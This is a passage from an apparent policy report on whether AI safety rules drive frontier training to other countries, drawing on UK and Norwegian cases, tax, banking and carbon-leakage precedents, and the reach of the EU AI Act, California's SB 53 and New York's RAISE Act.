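Copyright may be part of the reason. In December 2024 the UK government said that leading developers train in places with clearer or more permissive copyright rules. Onward's *Permission to learn* cites Stability AI, a London company that says all its training takes place outside the UK. Stability had a legal reason to stress this, because Getty Images had sued it in Britain and copyright law applies where the copying happens. The 2026 assessment concludes that current law "effectively prohibits" training foundation models in Britain, but it also lists energy costs and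 the availability of computing as possible reasons for the country's decline. UK companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

Apart from the effects of export controls, this is the best evidence that a legal rule has influenced where companies train. It fits the earlier distinction between territorial and market-access rules. A developer can avoid British copyright duties by copying the works abroad, and can then sell the finished model in Britain, although a court ruling on the status of models trained abroad and brought into the UK is under appeal. Training abroad would not avoid a safety duty that applied to every model sold in Britain.

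In April 2026, a year after its warning, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project that was to start with 8,000 chips in north-east England and could have grown to 31,000. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as waiting for the right conditions on "regulation and the cost of energy". The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as copyright law. But OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, and it gave up a direct deal for capacity in Norway at about the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that Google was taking a London data centre from Nscale, the developer OpenAI had been working with. That suggests Britain was still worth building in for some purposes, though Google could use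 the site to serve customers rather than to train models.

### Start-ups leaving Norway

Norway is not an EU member, but it adopts many EU laws in return for access to the single market, and its government planned to bring in parts of the AI Act in August 2026. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* describes several technology companies that had moved or announced moves before then. Their stated reasons had little to do with AI safety:

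- Gelato said it was moving to Sweden because of Norwegian taxes. Sweden is in the EU, so the move would not have avoided the AI Act.
- 1X, a robotics company, blamed its move to Silicon Valley on tax laws that made it harder to hire foreign engineers.
- Cognite, Norway's largest AI company, wanted faster growth in the United States.
- Consigli, which makes AI for construction, said that Britain was more open to innovation.

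At least one of these moves went ahead. Cognite opened its new headquarters in Arizona in December 2025. The City of Tempe's *Global industrial AI leader Cognite relocates HQ to Tempe* (2025) presents the move as a commitment to the North American market.

In this account, the AI Act is mainly a worry about the future. A Norwegian trade association told Computer Weekly that several early-stage companies were looking at Britain, where they would avoid the Act and find capital more easily. Bram Timmermans, who studies the industry at the Norwegian School of Economics, expected the Act to make little difference because most Norwegian AI companies build applications for industries such as fishing and energy. For the same reason, their departures are limited evidence about large training runs.

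Meanwhile, Norway was gaining large-scale computing. OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik in July 2025, with a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI never completed its direct deal there, but Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI now plans to use the capacity through Microsoft because that is cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Norway was losing company headquarters while gaining chips, so counting only one would misrepresent how companies respond to its laws.

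British start-ups give similar reasons for wanting to leave. The UK impact assessment cites a survey in which about one in three AI start-ups said they were considering relocation. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a main reason, compared with just over 10% for regulation. The survey recorded intentions, which firms may not act on.

### Products held back

Companies have been more willing to delay or withdraw products than to move training. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital regulation, list several examples. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU over regulatory concerns, and Apple said it would not bring its AI features to Europe because of antitrust rules. Apple also removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store because of new rules there, and OpenAI withdrew from China in 2024.

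None of these decisions required a company to move its training. Meta and Apple made their European decisions in 2024, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so those duties could have influenced the decisions only if the companies anticipated them.

Delays also appear common among smaller firms. The UK assessment cites research by ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays. More than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations. The assessment could not determine how far copyright was responsible, and ACT, the source of the figures, campaigns for lighter rules.

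Fritz and Giardini think that differences between countries' rules are a large part of the problem. They compared 11 national AI rulebooks and found different requirements even where governments had endorsed the same principles. A company may therefore skip a market to avoid a separate compliance process, even if the rules there are not especially strict. Common minimum rules would only partly help, since member countries could still add their own requirements. In its British submission, OpenAI similarly asked the government to support one set of global standards for labelling AI content instead of writing its own.

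### Power, permits and local resistance

Companies mostly cite physical conditions when they explain where they build data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives hydropower, low-cost energy, a cool climate and an established industrial base as the reasons for choosing Narvik. Permits also matter. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe*, a proposal from a European think tank, says that permits take more than 24 months in most EU countries and often more than 48, and recommends that the EU create special zones where authorities would have to decide within 180 days. Britain's AI Growth Zones have a similar purpose. These governments are competing for data centres by offering land, electricity and quick decisions, none of which requires weaker AI safety rules.

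Subsidies matter less than delay on the Carnegie Endowment's figures, and access to chips can override both, as the Chinese cases show.

Some places have stopped approving large data centres, as New York did in 2026 for sites above 50 megawatts. A developer facing a moratorium has to wait, build smaller or go to another state, however much safety testing it does. But the pause depends on a data centre's size, so it affects a site for ordinary cloud services as much as one for frontier training. New York also has an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and anyone who saw construction fall there after 2026 could easily attribute the drop to that law instead of the moratorium.

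### What regional shares of computing can show

The United States hosts almost 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, the EU about 5%, and China and everywhere else about a fifth, according to Epoch AI figures from 2025 that CFG cites. These figures can't establish that strict rules drive computing away, though critics of European regulation could cite the gap as evidence.

These figures describe one point in time, so they do not show whether data centres left the EU. The EU's share could be 5% because data centres moved out, because companies never built many there, or because the United States built faster. The timing also counts against the AI Act as the main cause. Data centres take years to plan and build, so companies must have decided on most of the capacity in the 2025 figures before the Act's duties for large models applied.

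Britain, which is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, is a rough check on the argument. Its government knows of no frontier training there either. Britain and much of the EU share high energy costs and slow grid connections. Copyright law may matter in Britain as well, so the comparison can't isolate its effect or that of the AI Act.

The totals also combine chips used for training with chips used to serve models to users, and they count chips by where they are, not by who uses them. A cluster in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share even if ByteDance uses all of it. An increase in Southeast Asia's share could therefore come from local demand, American investment or US export controls on China.

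*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the opposite claim, that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. This claim has the same weakness. The United States has attracted most of the computing with fairly light federal rules, and Europe has attracted little with stricter ones, but these facts don't show what would have happened if the rules had been reversed.

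### What would show that a safety rule moved training

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that companies would not move training under stricter rules. Most duties on large training runs so far involve reporting, testing and security, which cost little compared with a frontier run. No major AI power has banned runs above a certain size, so researchers have not been able to observe how companies respond to such a ban. Companies also publish little about where they train. The location of the Kimi K3 run remains uncertain even after a White House accusation and several newspaper investigations.

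A useful dataset would record each large run's training compute and dates, the countries where the chips were, and the companies that owned and used them. It would also need to record where the developer had planned to train before the rule appeared. Regulators could ask for most of this when a company notifies them of a run.

Suppose countries A and B each host ten runs a year above 10^26 FLOP, and A then introduces a strict rule at that threshold. The next year A hosts six and B hosts fourteen. Developers may have moved four runs to avoid the rule, or B may have attracted them by opening a large new power plant. The power plant would be the better explanation if smaller runs, which the rule doesn't cover, also shifted from A to B, while the rule would be the better explanation if they stayed in A. Researchers would also have to check whether developers in A had started planning runs just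 below the threshold, which would reduce A's count without anyone moving.

The comparison would need to start before the rule took effect, because companies act on what they expect. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that Chinese companies tried to reserve chips abroad in November 2026, when they thought Washington would soon restrict remote access. A study that began when the new rule took effect would have counted that rush as normal demand.

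Rental prices could give an earlier signal. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of renting a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian data centres tried to resell capacity meant for Chinese customers. The head of the company that compiles the price index attributed the fall to the US restrictions, although prices had already been falling in October. A similar drop in a country that had just adopted a safety rule would suggest that customers were leaving, but it wouldn't show whether they had been training models or serving users.

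The most direct evidence that a company moved training to avoid rules would be an internal comparison of possible sites showing that it preferred one country until the cost of that country's safety rule changed the ranking. Regulators and courts can sometimes demand such documents, but outside researchers usually have to rely on what companies choose to say.

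## What happened when tax, banking and carbon rules met mobile firms?

Strict and lax AI rules have not coexisted long enough for anyone to measure the effect. They have in corporate tax, bank regulation and carbon pricing, where economists have studied how much activity escaped the stricter rules. Activity that escaped Britain's bank rules offset about a third of their effect. Studies of Europe's carbon price up to 2014 mostly found no such escape. The global minimum tax is too new for a firm answer, but economists can already see what happens when the country with the most powerful companies refuses to take part.

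### How the minimum tax deals with low-tax countries

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. Profits are unusually easy to move. For example, a group can assign a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. Countries that depend on such arrangements don't want to raise their rates, so the agreement lets other governments collect the difference, up to the 15% minimum.

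Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) sets out the order in which countries may collect the minimum tax. The country where a multinational group earns the profit can first charge a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can charge the parent. If neither acts, other countries where the group operates can collect the money under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule.

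Suppose a group earns €100 million in a host country that taxes profits at 5%. The shortfall against the minimum is €10 million. The table shows who gets it, in millions of euros.

| Who charges a top-up tax | Host collects | Other governments collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The host | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| The parent's home country | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Other countries, through the backstop | 5 | 10 | 15 |

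Once any country charges the top-up tax, the group pays €15 million and the host's low rate no longer attracts it. If the host doesn't charge the tax, €10 million goes to a foreign treasury instead. Ireland, which competed for technology companies on tax for years, now collects the money itself. According to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026), the Irish government expects €5 billion from the higher rate in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term.

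The minimum tax has less effect on real investment, because the rules exclude some profit from the top-up if the group has staff and physical assets in the host country. If the exclusion covered €30 million of the €100 million, the top-up would fall to €7 million and the group would pay €12 million in total, so the low rate would still save it €3 million. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) examined 223 tax systems and found that the long decline in headline rates seems to have slowed since 2021. Low-tax countries now compete through incentives tied to real activity, such as credits for spending on research or equipment. A data centre is a physical asset, so the minimum tax is weakest on the kind of investment that matters most for AI training.

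### First results

The best early evidence comes from *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, a study by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that brokered the deal. It compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. The two sets should be similar, except that only the groups above the threshold owe the tax. Thomas, reporting the results for Reuters in July 2026, put the first year's extra revenue at €79–109 billion, or 2.4–3.4% of global corporate tax receipts. The OECD (2026) found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment among the groups that owed the tax.

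That is reassuring, but one year is a short time for investment to respond. Comparing groups near the €750 million threshold also reveals little about the very largest groups, which have the most subsidiaries to move profits between. For the longer run, the OECD relies on a model, which predicts that the tax will reduce profit shifting by 23–45%, leaving more than half of it in place. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, a critical commentary, points out that profit shifting was already declining before the tax. Any further fall will therefore be hard to attribute to the tax.

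Common rules have not produced uniform results either. Baumgart, Blaufus and Paczkowski (2026), in *Expected burdens of the global minimum tax*, found that only 22.5% of the firms they studied recognised a positive liability. The burden differed considerably between countries, and the differences were associated with how strongly each country enforces its tax law. Common minimum rules for AI training could also impose uneven burdens if one member's inspectors were much less thorough than another's.

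### What an exemption for the largest home country does

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the tax deal had no force in the United States. His administration objected most to the backstop, which would let foreign governments tax an American group's profits even if the United States had not adopted the rules. In May, Congress drafted a retaliatory tax, section 899, on payments to people and companies from countries that applied the backstop. The G7 countries gave way in June, and Congress dropped the tax, as Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* recounts. The wider group of 147 jurisdictions accepted the concession on 5 January 2026.

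Groups with a US parent can now avoid both the home-country charge and the backstop, but they still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries that have them. The United States has its own 14% minimum on foreign profits, but it applies to a group's worldwide average tax rate. If an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5% and another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25%, its average rate is 15%, so it owes nothing more at home. The international rules apply to each country separately, so under them the group would owe $10 million on the profits taxed at 5%.

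Whether anyone now collects that $10 million depends on the host. Before the exemption, if a host dropped its top-up tax, another government would have collected the money and the company would have saved nothing. Now an American group would keep it, so a low rate can attract American profits again. Hosts can't limit this benefit to American groups, because a domestic top-up tax counts under the rules only if it does not discriminate. But City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* notes that a tax haven with mostly American investment could abandon its top-up tax altogether.

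That had not happened on a large scale by January 2026, when Bruegel counted 46 jurisdictions with a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. Ireland's forecast in December suggests that at least one major host of American companies plans to keep collecting the tax. But other countries may want the same exemption as the United States. In July 2026 it was still the only country that had one, though Koch and colleagues cite a report that Brazil had asked for an exemption. A company could also try to qualify by moving its legal seat, and Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that some foreign groups will move their parent company to the United States.

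The minimum tax survived the exemption for American groups because they earn their low-taxed profits in other countries, which can tax them. Minimum rules for AI training would be harder to sustain with the same exemption, because American developers have most of their computing in the United States. If the United States exempted them, other governments would have few training runs on their own territory to regulate and would have to rely on market-access rules.

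The top-up tax is also hard to copy for AI training. A tax shortfall is a sum of money, so it makes little difference which government collects it or whether it does so a year late. As a rough equivalent, another government can test a finished model before the developer sells it there, but it can't retroactively protect the model's parameters from theft during training or undo a run that exceeded a cap. A host country also earns revenue by charging the minimum tax, but would mostly take on supervision costs by requiring safety tests.

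### How British bank rules leaked

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners, so it can absorb losses before depositors and lenders are affected. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, agreed that internationally active banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Countries could set a higher minimum.

Britain's regulator did demand more. It set a separate requirement for each bank, which averaged 10.8% between 1998 and 2007 and reached 23% in one case. These requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches in Britain. A branch is legally part of its parent and answers to the parent's home regulator, which typically required 8%. Two banks could therefore compete for the same borrower in London under different rules.

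*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) measured what followed, using confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. When the regulator raised a bank's capital requirement by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, the bank reduced its lending by roughly 7%. To separate the rule's effect from general changes in loan demand, the paper used only the part of the regulated banks' lending that changes in the requirements could explain. For each 1% by which the rule reduced regulated banks' lending, foreign branches that lent to the same industries increased theirs by about 3%.

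The branches were much smaller, with average lending of £0.63 billion a quarter against £9.5 billion for a regulated bank, but there were more of them. The share of the reduction that they offset was therefore

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33.

About a third of the rule's effect on lending leaked. This estimate holds only if the regulator did not change a bank's requirements in response to its lending prospects. Aiyar and colleagues give good reasons to believe it did not. The regulator focused on banks' organisation and systems, and its decisions did not track banks' loan write-offs. Aiyar and colleagues think a third is probably a lower bound, because borrowers could also have gone to banks abroad or issued bonds. Leakage could be much lower in a country with fewer foreign branches than Britain.

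The branches were generally subject to the 8% minimum, and the leakage came from the extra requirement Britain had added above it. In the condition for staying, H ≤ A + M + pL, the cost of moving, M, was almost zero because the branches were already in London and knew the market, so a gap of about three percentage points was enough to cause leakage. An international minimum for AI would likewise leave its strictest members exposed wherever a company under laxer rules could easily take over the work.

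The regulated banks lent less and their competitors lent more, without the regulated banks having to relocate. The AI equivalent would be a safety review that delayed Tern, the invented company, by eight weeks while a developer based elsewhere signed up Tern's customers. Tern would not have moved, so a count of companies that had relocated would show no leakage.

Some of the switching probably happened inside companies. Many foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain, and preliminary work by the same authors suggested that these groups moved loans from one to the other. Their companion paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), concluded that preventing arbitrage between regulated banks and foreign branches would require international cooperation.

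By then, banking supervisors had designed a remedy. Under the Basel III rules, a country can require banks to hold extra capital against lending in its economy during a boom, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Other members then apply the same requirement to their own banks' lending in that country, an arrangement called reciprocity. Aiyar and colleagues expected it to close the branch loophole. Reciprocity goes further than a common minimum, because members help enforce each other's stricter rules. In an AI agreement, country B could promise to hold its own developers to country A's testing standard whenever they trained or sold in A.

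Bank lending is easier to replace than frontier training. Britain had 173 branches ready to lend, and a borrower could use money from any of them equally well. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so the amount of leakage depends on whether any of them is outside the rule and close enough in capability to take customers from those inside it.

### Did Europe's carbon price drive factories away?

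The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, limits the total emissions of about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. Operators need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and trading in these permits sets a price per tonne. Steel and cement makers outside Europe did not pay that price, so governments feared "carbon leakage", in which production moves abroad and the emissions continue there.

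In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2021), Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues tested whether the EU's carbon trading system had pushed emissions out of Europe. They studied 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, because companies that already operate in several regions can shift production most easily. Of these, 261 owned sites covered by the system. Europe's share of total emissions did not fall faster at regulated companies than at unregulated ones, as it should have if regulated companies were moving emissions abroad. This was true even in the industries that the European Commission considered most at risk. Regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to the others, with no significant increase elsewhere.

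A study can fail to find leakage simply because its data are too noisy. The researchers therefore calculated the most leakage that their data could have hidden, which was about 14% of the reduction in Europe, or about 6% for companies that already had European emissions when they entered the data. They accept, however, that economic shocks in particular regions could have masked some movement.

Their method would miss cases where a regulated company lost business to a foreign rival, which was the main form of leakage in British banking. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) tested for this in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* by studying trade. If foreign producers were gaining business this way, Europe should have imported more of the goods that its carbon price made expensive, and more of the carbon emitted in making them. They found no evidence of this either. Carbon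 costs varied widely between products, from 0.1% to 50% of the final price in an early version of their work, so a strong effect should have been visible.

### Free permits and low prices

These results come from a mild rule. The price of a permit fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and many companies received most of their permits free. An industry qualified for these free permits if the carbon price would raise its costs enough, if it traded heavily with the rest of the world, or both. CE Delft (2021) reports that about 60% of industrial sectors, representing 95% of emissions, met these criteria in 2009.

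Free permits reduce the incentive to leave without removing the incentive to pollute less. A steelworks that emits 100,000 tonnes a year would pay €2 million if it had to buy all its permits at €20 each. If it got 90,000 free, it would pay €200,000. Each tonne it avoided would still save it €20, because it could buy one permit fewer or sell one it didn't need. But if it closed and moved abroad, it would avoid paying only €200,000 and would lose its free permits.

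Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could not tell whether free permits or low permit prices explained the absence of leakage. Either way, their finding supports only the conclusion that modest differences between countries' rules do not drive companies out, particularly if the government compensates them. Permit prices have risen considerably since 2018 and free permits have become scarcer, so results from before 2014 may not hold now.

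Some research on the same period did find movement. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite Aichele and Felbermayr, who found that countries with Kyoto Protocol emissions targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon from countries without them. They also cite Koch and Basse Mama (2016), who found that the trading system encouraged German multinationals to invest abroad, mainly a small group of companies with relatively little fixed capital.

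The German finding helps explain why lending shifted to escape the rules and steelmaking mostly didn't. A blast furnace stays where it is for decades, while a bank branch can make a new loan within weeks. AI training resembles both. A developer that owns a data centre costing billions is tied to its location, like a steelmaker, until it needs another one. A developer that rents its chips can move its next training run to another country when the lease ends, as Chinese companies have done in response to export controls.

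A government could copy free carbon permits by paying for the safety tests it requires, or by giving developers that stay some public computing capacity. This would reduce direct costs but not the cost of delay, which made up most of Tern's total.

### Charging at the border

The EU is replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has applied to goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at a price linked to the EU permit price. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The EU plans to phase out free permits for these industries by 2034 as the charge increases.

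The deduction works much like the top-up tax. Suppose the EU price is €70 a tonne and an exporting country charges €20. The importer owes the remaining €50 to the EU. If the exporting country raised its price to €70, selling steel to Europe would cost the same, but the exporting country's government would collect all the money. So the charge gives other countries a reason to adopt a carbon price without requiring them to sign an agreement.

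It is too early to say how well this works, because importers do not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until 2027. The charge protects European producers from cheaper imports at home, but a European steelmaker selling in Brazil or India still competes with rivals that pay no carbon price. A market-access rule for AI likewise would not cover sales outside the market that imposes it.

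### Nordhaus's climate club

A border charge removes the advantage of producing under lax rules. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus instead examined what would persuade governments to join an agreement. Each country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does better by staying out and letting others act.

Suppose ten identical countries can each adopt a rule that costs the adopting country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten adopt it, each ends up with 10 − 5 = 5. A country that drops out saves 5 and loses only 1, so it ends up with 9. Every country has the same incentive to drop out, so the agreement collapses, even though each would be better off with it than with no rule, which would leave them all at 0.

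If each member imposes a penalty of 0.6 on each outsider, a country that leaves a group of ten loses 5.4 in penalties from the nine remaining members. That is more than the 4 it gains by leaving, so it stays. With only three members, an outsider loses just 1.8 and has no reason to join. An eighth country wants to join only once seven are already in. Penalties can therefore hold a large group together, but they don't explain how it forms.

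Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model of the world with 15 regions. Members of his club agreed on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of carbon content. Without the tariff, only coalitions that did very little were stable. With small tariffs, a large coalition held together and made deep emissions cuts. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs up to 10%, and found that higher carbon prices made it harder to keep countries in. An AI floor would face the same trade-off, since a penalty large enough to sustain a testing requirement might be far too small to sustain a cap.

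The model assumes that outsiders accept the tariff and do not retaliate. The minimum tax gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its backstop was a kind of penalty on countries that stayed out, and when it threatened American companies, the United States made a larger threat in return and won an exemption. A club can pressure small outsiders much more easily than one whose market its members need. For AI, members might withhold chips instead of imposing tariffs, but they would still risk retaliation.

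### What is different about AI training

Because there are few frontier developers, each one's decision to stay or leave has a large effect on leakage, and leakage is harder to estimate statistically. The carbon researchers could rule out leakage above 14% because they had data on more than a thousand companies. If five developers each did a fifth of the world's frontier training and one left, leakage would jump from zero to 20%, and no statistical study could have predicted it from the behaviour of the other four. But a regulator with only five companies to watch can talk to each of them and notice early if one is planning to leave.

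Chip supply gives governments a form of control that they lack in tax, banking and carbon regulation. A country can become a tax haven by passing a law, and a bank can open a branch with a licence and some staff. A country that wants to host frontier training also needs advanced chips, which the few countries that supply them can withhold.

Harm from AI may also be less evenly spread than harm from bank lending or carbon emissions, because a single dangerous model might cause most of it. A third of the effect of Britain's bank rules leaked, but the rest still did some good, and each tonne of carbon that leaks cancels the benefit of only one tonne saved. If a rule made nine AI training runs out of ten safer but the tenth moved abroad and produced a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the strict country could suffer as much as if it had never regulated. Leakage of 10% would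 then be a poor guide to how much protection was lost. The carbon comparison is closer for risks that add up gradually across many models, such as fraud.

Governments have long competed for banks and factories, mainly for the jobs and tax revenue. Many also see frontier AI as a source of military and economic power. This makes them more reluctant both to accept a rule that might slow their own developers and to let a leading developer leave. A government that would let a steelworks move abroad might block the export of a frontier developer's chips or the sale of the company, and the developer would have to include that risk in pL, the expected penalty for leaving.

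## Can one country's rule reach training done elsewhere?

A government with a large market can regulate training abroad without other countries' agreement by setting conditions on the sale of the finished model. The European Union already does this, and it can fine a developer in California or Beijing that breaks its rules. This ability to regulate through sales is the strongest argument for acting alone. The approach works on developers that want European customers, but much less well on models that a company keeps for itself, gives away or sells only elsewhere.

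### What the laws attach to

Under *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act, the Act covers a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It doesn't matter where the training chips are, so the rule works almost entirely through market access. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

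The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it places heavier duties on the provider. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold.

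The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A provider has to reserve chips for a large run in advance, so it usually knows before the run starts that it will cross the threshold. A company training in Texas for the European market may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run begins.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, even if it earned only €1 billion of that in Europe. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market.

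California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the invented company Tern would lose from four hours of delay at $50 million a week.

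California's SB 53 does not specify where training must happen, so its reach depends on the state's power over companies that are based or do business there. It applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mainly because they have their headquarters in California, so they would not avoid it by training in Nevada. For a developer based elsewhere, it works more like a condition of doing business in the state.

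New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it combines a territorial rule with a market-access rule.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Market-access |
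| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, model and incident reports, summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation | Home-company and market-access |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Territorial and market-access |

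US states have some room to regulate production elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. The larger threat to state AI laws is federal action. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself override SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. At the federal level, developers have so far faced bills, voluntary commitments and informal pressure, but no statute that sets safety duties for large training runs.

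### When a rule spreads beyond its own market

A market-access rule can have a wider influence through the Brussels effect, which gave the whole world iPhones with USB-C ports. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2022, takes five conditions for this from the legal scholar Anu Bradford:

- The market is large enough that companies would lose a lot by leaving it.
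- The government has the expertise and resources to enforce the rule.
- Its lawmakers and voters want strict rules.
- Companies can't escape by moving whatever the rule regulates.
- Making a separate version for the strict market costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

Josephson considered a California rule that would require certain safety features in any model above a compute threshold. He put the chance of it spreading beyond the state at about 20%, and the chance for a rule on personal data in training sets at about 80%. He judged that California's market was large enough and that the state could set up a regulator. A rule based on where training happens would fail the fourth condition, because firms could train outside the state. Google, for example, had no data centres in California but two just over the border in Nevada. A rule covering every model that entered the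 state would meet the condition.

He had two main doubts. First, nobody seemed to want such a rule. He searched for about an hour and found no serious public discussion of regulating models by size. Second, developers save snapshots of a model during training, so a company on a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could sell Californians the snapshot from a third of the way through, which would not exceed a threshold of 10^26, and sell the finished model everywhere else.

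In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The milder SB 53 became law a year later, and New York then amended the RAISE Act to follow it closely. This is the legislative version of the California effect, in which other states copy California's rule. Josephson's example is car emissions, where twelve eastern states asked in 1994 to adopt California's standards.

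The snapshot problem also depends on how lawmakers wrote the rule. SB 53's duties apply to a developer because it has trained a large model, so they would still apply if it sold Californians a weaker snapshot. Selling snapshots would also be commercially awkward, since a rival could offer the same customers a finished model.

It is harder to tell whether companies have changed what they do outside California. Anyone anywhere can read a published safety framework, so that part of SB 53 spreads automatically. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the law existed, and they already did much of what it requires. Josephson's forecast was also about a rule that requires a particular safety feature. SB 53 doesn't require one, and no state has adopted such a rule.

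Researchers who study the EU disagree on the same question. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can comply with the AI Act separately for Europe. When the EU's data protection law took effect, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and keeping a laxer version for other countries made little sense. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act, apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide because customising a model for each market would cost too much.

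Both arguments are plausible, but for different duties. A company can easily limit paperwork to one market, but security is harder to limit because a thief who steals the parameters from a data centre in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. Test results also apply wherever the company sells the same model. The duties that matter most during training are therefore the most likely to spread, provided the company sells its best model in Europe. Some companies have delayed European launches instead.

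The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta refused in 2025, as PPC Land reported. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show this another way. Schwab and colleagues write that following the code doesn't give a company a formal presumption of compliance. Only official EU technical standards can do that, and none yet exist for general-purpose models.

### Models used only inside the company

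A developer that never sells a model may avoid the AI Act altogether, because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model combined with the software people need to use it. Article 2 covers a system when a provider sells it or puts it into service, which includes "own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, it mentions only placing the model on the market, so a company could argue that a model it uses only internally has never been placed on the market.

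Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds this argument unpersuasive, because a company that gives its staff a frontier model has normally already built it into a system. The Commission takes a middle position, counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Its interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

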